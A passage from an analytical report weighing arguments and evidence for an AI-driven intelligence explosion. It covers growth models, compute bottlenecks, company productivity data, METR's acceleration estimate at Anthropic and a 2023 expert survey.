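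All of this is compatible with acceleration, because r already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The semiconductor figures are even evidence against Thorstad's objection. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips could have designed their successors and put them to work at once, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. Drug research supports Thorstad better, and nobody knows whether AI software will resemble chips or drug research after another ten doublings. His objection therefore bears mainly on how long an acceleration could last, since r could start above 1 and fall below it well before AI was far beyond human level.

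Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks, steps that AI cannot speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the last tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The arithmetic is right, and it rules out unlimited acceleration as long as the slow tenth stays slow. But at ten times the present pace, a laboratory would make five years of progress in six months, so someone who claims only that years of progress will fit into months could accept this limit. A bottleneck that made up half of the process would be far more serious, since it would limit the speedup to a factor of two.

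Physical limits could also stall the acceleration. Engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits apply to hardware, and a software-driven intelligence explosion doesn't need better hardware. Software must have limits too, but no one knows how far away they are. The hardware limits matter more for feedback through chips, though advocates are more confident about chips than about software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, and both chip loops would have to wait for factories.

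### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad's fifth objection is that growth in computing power should not be mistaken for equal growth in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would say. If intelligence instead rises much more slowly than computing power, explosive growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

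However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. A chess rating 400 points higher corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and one 800 points higher to about a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so those odds grow exponentially. Neither scale measures the amount of research that AI systems do, which is the quantity in the growth equation. Thorstad's objection is weak against improvements that merely make AI cheaper to run, but it does challenge the questionable assumption that more efficient training adds proportionally to the research staff. A forecast that depends on that assumption could be much too fast.

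### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the best-known philosophical arguments for an explosion overcome these doubts. David Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

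Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing shows little about what happens after many rounds of improvement, since the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that the gap in design skill was small. Both criticisms succeed. Today's advocates can do better by citing measurements of r, which concern research effort and not intelligence. But part of the first criticism still applies, because those measurements also come from a limited stretch of history and people use them to predict what would happen over many further doublings.

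Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers could quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, feed an AI far more text, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these three plausible but too modest. Absorbing the Library of Congress, for instance, would give a machine knowledge that humanity already has. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might be enough, and that a system might cross a threshold after which its general reasoning drives its own improvement. Thorstad says these two merely restate the hope they are meant to support.

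If constant design effort doubles a system's capacity, I, every 18 months, its gains per month grow in proportion to I, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Once the system supplies the design effort itself, effort also grows in proportion to I. Capacity then grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom says an 18-month doubling time roughly matches the historical record of Moore's law combined with better software.

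Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He is right, but correcting for this changes less than he suggests. Chip capacity rose about three-million-fold while effort rose eighteen-fold, so recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8. Growth proportional to I^1.8 still reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising because he counts the effort needed for each doubling, whereas Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for each unit. To defeat the argument, Thorstad also needs his claim that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware capacity, and Bostrom offers no evidence against it.

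### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests require computing power. Whether that requirement would stop a software-driven intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose that a laboratory's research effort is

F = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and both start at 1. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. AI then multiplies the labour by a hundred while the computers stay the same.

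If σ = 2, research effort rises to (½ + ½ · 10)², or about 30 times its old level. Labour and computing power are substitutes in this case, because the additional researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. If σ = 0.5, research effort rises to 1 / (½ + ½ · 0.01), or just under 2 times its old level, and no number of researchers could raise it above 2. Labour and computing power are complements in this case, because researchers produce ideas faster than the available computers can test them.

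Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of computers caps research effort, and software can grow explosively only if ideas get easier to find as it improves. But then a fixed staff of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

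They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and include staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used in training. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs should raise its ratio of computing power to staff by σ%.

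Measured this way, σ is 2.58, so computing power and labour are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. Here σ was −0.10, a value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

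The two answers differ because the specifications use different prices. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The first specification uses the price of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages, so on that measure companies were buying more computing as it got cheaper and letting it replace labour. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. Companies' willingness to spend more despite the rising price suggests they couldn't do without the computing.

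Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the almost perfect fit. The first estimate has better data but is also fragile. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

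More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second specification, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict full-size results from runs a thousandth the size, the same computers could do a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, though some small experiments may reveal little about much larger models. To prevent the bottleneck from returning, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at this extrapolation as their numbers grew.

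Unlike most of Thorstad's objections, this one weakens even the modest versions of the takeoff claim. With σ near zero and no improvement in extrapolation, a million additional AI researchers might not even double the pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, models another way around the problem, a loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data. This could keep progress accelerating, but software alone would no longer drive the explosion, which would have to wait for chips and data centres.

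### Data and tasks that resist automation

Language models learned most of what they know from internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. People may also find it hard to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts, checking them by computer, and training the model on the ones that worked. Much AI research can be checked in a similar way, because an AI system can change some code and measure whether training got faster. Biology is less suited to this method, since a cell culture takes days to grow and the results are noisy. A shortage of data could therefore leave AI far beyond humans at improving software and much closer to them elsewhere. This would count against forecasts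 of superintelligence in every field within two years, but less against forecasts of a burst of software progress.

Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI for a long time, and in Tadepalli's model such tasks cap total output. But the cap rises as AI takes over more of them. If the tasks had to be done in sequence and AI halved the time needed for the steps still done by people every six months, the maximum speedup would also double every six months.

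Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this question for the whole economy, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive if this feedback, together with the research that higher output pays for, is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

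The argument shows that bottlenecks needn't stall the acceleration, but it assumes a speed of automation that a sceptic would dispute. The last few tasks could well be the hardest, such as deciding which research programme is worth a year of a company's computing power. Six years is also longer than most fast-takeoff claims allow, and the simulation depends on progress outside software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones names three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Companies publish some information about the first two, but there is very little data on the third, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

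### Research that has to wait its turn

Even a laboratory that used AI for every task couldn't do everything at once. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do this in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and probably repeat this several times.

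Standard growth models have no such limit. Trammell (2026) adds one in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* by including "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them in parallel. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers but could organise only 100,000 of them, the other 19.9 million would add nothing.

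The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing continued acceleration. Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for one is incomplete because hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents only repeat one another's work.

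AI researchers should be easier to organise than people, since a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher. A company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates, whereas each new Ava would be as good as the first and could retrain in another speciality. A critic replied that a company made up entirely of Avas would be prone to groupthink because they would all share her blind spots. Trammell partly agrees, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, but he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Both sides could be right, since the tenth Ava might be very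 useful even if the ten-millionth adds almost nothing. In that case, the pace of research could jump at first, but the acceleration would be hard to sustain.

Training takes time for a similar reason. It is a long chain of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so beyond a certain point more chips don't make it faster. If training became ten times as efficient because it needed fewer steps, a three-month run would take about nine days. Developers could then choose between many quick, modest generations and a few slow, ambitious ones. But even with nine-day generations, a takeoff from human level to far beyond it within days is very hard to believe.

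### Chollet and "normal technology"

Other sceptics doubt the basic idea of an intelligence that improves itself. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for some situation, and that most of what people can do comes from the tools, books and institutions of the civilisation around them. He argued that a brilliant machine would be one contributor to that civilisation and couldn't improve itself much in isolation. His main example of a self-improving system was science, which he thought had advanced at a roughly steady rate although its resources had grown exponentially.

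The point about civilisation works better against a single isolated genius than against millions of AI copies that have absorbed much of what civilisation has written down and can build tools for one another. The example of science is a version of the argument that ideas get harder to find, so its force again depends on r. Chollet later proposed defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he designed abstract puzzles to test for it. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on them in December 2024, he called the result an important jump in capability. This changed his view of what current models could do, but his argument against an explosion doesn't depend on that view.

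In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed the economy only as factories reorganised around it. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them, and they expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a strong reason to doubt that world output would double within a year of a laboratory breakthrough. It has much less bearing on the speed of AI research, where a company that invents a tool can start using it the same day. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much.

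### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the simplest sceptical argument, that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good predicted one. No system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and experiments meant to produce it have levelled off after one or two rounds. Humans devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025. El Louadi concludes that this record should lower our credence in a near-term catastrophe.

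His central observation has held up through most of 2026. In September, Chan and colleagues wrote that the gains from automating AI research hadn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they thought the newest systems were probably approaching it. His description of people in control at every stage has held up less well. Working without help, AI systems have since outperformed human experts on an AI safety research problem. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

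The bigger difficulty is that the sixty years provide almost no evidence either way. The hypothesis concerns what happens once AI can do AI research, and for nearly all of that time it couldn't. Suppose Maria, who started with a credence of 0.2 in self-sustaining acceleration through software, thinks the chance of seeing no explosion by the end of 2025 was 99% if the hypothesis is true and 100% if it is false. The uneventful record should then lower her credence from 0.2 to 0.198. The next few years could change it much more. If AI came to do nearly all the research at the leading companies and progress failed to speed up, El Louadi's argument would become very good.

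He has two other pieces of evidence. One is a graph on which AI improves smoothly, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated the curve from the growth of computing power and a fixed scaling law, a formula that relates computing power to performance, so it would have looked just as smooth if software progress had been accelerating. Actual measurements are less smooth. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of task that AI can complete used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. More computing power and new training methods could explain the change, so it doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

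The other piece of evidence is that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rising cost is real, but as with semiconductors, it has to be compared with how much the technology improved. MMLU is a poor measure of that because its maximum score is 100, which leaves less room for gains as scores rise. Going from 44 to 60.1 removes 29% of a model's errors, and going from 88 to 91.6 removes 30%.

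### A burst of progress that ends

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophers' criticisms and concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety. That conclusion fits the objections. Physical limits, training time and the difficulty of coordinating millions of researchers make it unlikely that progress would accelerate without end, or that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in days. None of them rules out a year or two in which progress runs several times faster than before. Scarce computing power for experiments might rule that out, but the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

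Thorstad points out that giving up the extreme version makes the classic risk argument harder to defend. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have more time to catch up and people have more time to respond. If it ends up less powerful, the argument's defenders have to explain how it could cause a catastrophe. These points are reasonable, but a short burst of progress wouldn't give people much of that extra time. If AI made five years of progress in one year and then stopped improving, a government that needed three years to pass a law would still be two years late.

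## What AI companies' own records show so far

AI systems have done a large part of the work at leading AI companies only since 2025, so direct evidence about the feedback loop covers less than two years. To update on an observation, we multiply the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The laboratory's announcement that Maria heard had a ratio of 3, so it raised her odds on self-sustaining acceleration through software from 1:4 to 3:4. If both sides would have expected an observation, its ratio is close to 1 and it should change the odds very little, however impressive it is.

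The main rival to Maria's claim is that progress will level off, perhaps after a year or two of unusual speed.

### AI's share of the work

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Anthropic counted the lines that went into production and could be traced to Claude. This probably understates the share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

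Chan and colleagues report a more demanding measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. They found that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The figure depends on what counts as high-level supervision, and the work AI completes this way probably includes many of the easier tasks.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, according to Li and colleagues, and its staff were running more experiments and delegating harder tasks. But agent time measures input, so a day an agent spends making no progress counts as much as a day it spends solving the problem. OpenAI also acknowledged that its computing power had grown, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate, and that people still had to steer the work.

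These figures don't distinguish the two claims very well. Someone who expects progress to level off can also expect AI to write most of the code, just as compilers took over writing most machine instructions. If Maria thinks the 80% figure had a probability of 0.9 under self-sustaining acceleration and 0.7 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 and her credence rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The jump from 1% to 26% in five months is somewhat stronger evidence, because it would have surprised people who expected most research tasks to resist automation, though the share could still stop at, say, 50%.

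### From code written to research done

If a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them instant, the project still takes the other 20 hours, so it runs five times faster. Further improvement in the 80 hours can't increase that speedup. If AI instead does the 80 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times faster.

Writing 80% of the code is also much less than doing 80% of the work, since researchers have to choose experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues. If coding takes up half of a 100-hour project and AI does 80% of the coding instantly, 60 hours remain and the project runs only about 1.7 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole project 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the work may also grow. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code increased.

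AI's share of the code can also rise because AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have written. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 lines of little value, AI's share is 80% but useful output has barely changed. For this reason, a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut one class of errors a thousandfold, but they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have started on them earlier.

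Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out the gain in research from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This is more than the factor of 2 from making half of the work instant, because in the model researchers can use more code in place of other work. For example, they might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa argues that some of this substitution must be happening. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers could at most have doubled their code output, but they wrote eight times as much as before.

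That argument assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time, and Kwa admits that they may write some for fun. AI also tends to write more lines for the same task. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, although with only ten developers, the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

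Faster researchers still need computers for their experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55. By this rule, researchers working 2.5 times as fast would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, so eight times as much code may correspond to less than twice the pace of progress.

### What developers report and what trials find

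In the early-2025 trial, the best-known controlled study of AI and programming, METR randomly decided which of the developers' tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity in late 2026. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

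Such estimates now make up most of the evidence. When METR wanted to measure the effect of newer tools, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that it couldn't run a proper randomised trial. Instead, METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers. Their median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They put the increase in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure fits poorly with the slowdown in the trial, so the later figures may be too high as well.

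Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

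Productivity gains of this size are likely whether or not progress keeps accelerating, so their likelihood ratio is only a little above 1. But they are strong evidence for the much weaker claim that AI speeds up AI research at all.

### Longer tasks

METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. These measurements don't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. METR could determine only that Mythos Preview's figure was at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had already expanded the test in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take people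 eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

Task length has been doubling faster since 2024 than before, but the Claude figures show no further acceleration. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first of those two years and eightfold in the second. Three models are far too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't support the idea that a feedback loop was already shortening the doubling time.

The timing of the earlier change also suggests another cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. AI was writing very little of the companies' code then. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress can therefore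 almost double in speed without AI doing the research, so any later doubling would be weaker evidence that AI is doing it.

Success on these tests can also overstate how useful a system is at work. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, and the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter than the length usually reported. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

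### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is about the pace of progress. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

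The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

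Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

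Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In August it reported a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. METR used the private version of that report to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The difference is well within the uncertainty, but it matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling.

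This is better evidence than the share of code. If a shortage of computing power for experiments made extra researchers almost useless, AI assistance could hardly have doubled the pace. But the pace would also double during a burst of progress that later ends, and Anthropic was adding computers throughout, whereas a software-driven intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware. Suppose Maria gives the finding a probability of 0.6 under self-sustaining acceleration and 0.3 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises her credence in self-sustaining acceleration from 0.20 to 0.33. She shouldn't also multiply by separate ratios for the code, the staff polls and the task lengths as if they were independent, because they largely describe the same models at the same company.

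People also disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Giving these equal weight, Cotra squares the two-to-threefold gain and gets a required labour speedup of four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, that speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, and she puts the required speedup today at perhaps tenfold.

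Others have proposed very different figures for the speedup in labour needed to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that 3.5-fold is enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses fivefold, and criticises an Anthropic estimate that works out at about fortyfold. If we extend the same kind of formula to a thousandfold speedup in labour with computing power held fixed, progress becomes about 45 times as fast on the 3.5-fold figure and less than four times as fast on the fortyfold one. So reports of enormous productivity gains at Anthropic do not simply support the fast-takeoff claim. If progress has only doubled, additional labour adds much less if Anthropic's researchers work ten times faster than if they work three times faster.

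### Why the two camps may go on disagreeing

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced systems, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The workshop concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the two groups assume different things about how AI research works.

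Someone who thinks research is mostly small improvements will see the 80% of code and the 26% of work as early stages of full automation. Anthropic argues along these lines, saying that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People who think progress depends on a few researchers' judgement about what to try will take the same figures to mean that the easy part is being automated. Both groups expected roughly these results, so neither has much reason to change its mind.

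The groups should differ more sharply over evidence about judgement itself. Anthropic chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated the AI's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Choosing moments when the human went wrong favoured the models, however. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge rated the AI's suggestion higher about 20% of the time. If that 20% rose to 50% over the next year or two, people who expect the need for human judgement to slow a takeoff would have to reconsider.

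The workshop also took place before METR's investigation. The pace of progress is harder to explain away than the amount of code, and the two groups will predict increasingly different paces if AI takes over more of the work. A doubled pace is compatible with both views, but a tenfold pace that was still rising would be very hard to reconcile with an early plateau.

### How soon acceleration would be visible

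Early acceleration looks much like steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to tell them apart under very favourable conditions. The observer sees every improvement to AI software as soon as it arrives, and knows the initial pace and exactly how much faster improvements would come if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide which kind of growth is occurring, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

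If progress is accelerating, the average wait gets shorter after each improvement. The difference is tiny at first but accumulates, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. When each improvement raises the logarithm of the pace by a small amount ℓ, the observer needs about 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements. The results below use Chan and colleagues' averages, for which r is 1.39.

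| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the curve is vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left, but if it comes in doublings, the observer recognises it only when progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start. The vertical line comes from the idealised model, so the last column should be read as a comparison between the rows, not as a forecast.

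Acceleration is harder to detect in practice, because real observers don't know the initial pace, how strong the acceleration would be or when it would start. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. A total can also seem to accelerate when none of its parts do. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. As Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

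People outside the companies see a few new models a year, not the hundreds of improvements that went into them, so they can't detect the acceleration from those releases any sooner than they could from the companies' full records.

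## What researchers and forecasters believe, and how much that counts

People who can't examine the companies' records can still consult AI researchers and experienced forecasters, who have given many numerical estimates about a fast takeoff. Unlike the percentages from growth models, these estimates are personal judgements, made in answer to various questions.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those it could reach. Each respondent got only some of the questions, so about 300 people answered each of the three on an intelligence explosion (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

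AI Impacts asked one group how likely an argument was to be broadly correct, and 299 people answered. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
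|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% |

Only the 29% of researchers in the top two rows definitely thought the argument more likely right than wrong. People often add the third row and report that 53% gave the argument at least even odds, but that middle band begins at 41%, so the 53% includes anyone who would have said 45%. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly, the median would be about 43%.

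The 43% figure isn't a credence in a fast takeoff. Respondents had to judge what would follow if AI did nearly all research, and whether the feedback loop "could" make technological progress ten times faster, which is easier to accept than a forecast that it will. On the other hand, the argument covers all technology, and AI software could improve rapidly without medicine or engineering also going ten times faster.

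The other two groups had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in one group gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of that point, and 80% within thirty. In the other group, the median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Most of these researchers thought AI would probably far surpass people eventually, but they expected it to take much longer than two years.

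However, the 10% applies to a period that starts very late, when AI can do every job. AI could take over AI research well before then, and a burst of software progress might already be finished. The 10% is therefore a poor guide to how likely AI is to go far beyond humans within two years of matching the best AI researchers.

The closest AI Impacts came to asking about the orthogonality thesis was a question about a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a highly capable system may pursue an objective that doesn't match human values. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 86% thought this was at least a moderately important problem, and 54% rated it very important or higher. It is hard to hold that view without accepting that a capable system could have bad goals, so most respondents probably accept some weak form of the thesis. Their answers don't show whether they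 accept Yudkowsky's strong form, and someone can think a problem is important but unlikely.

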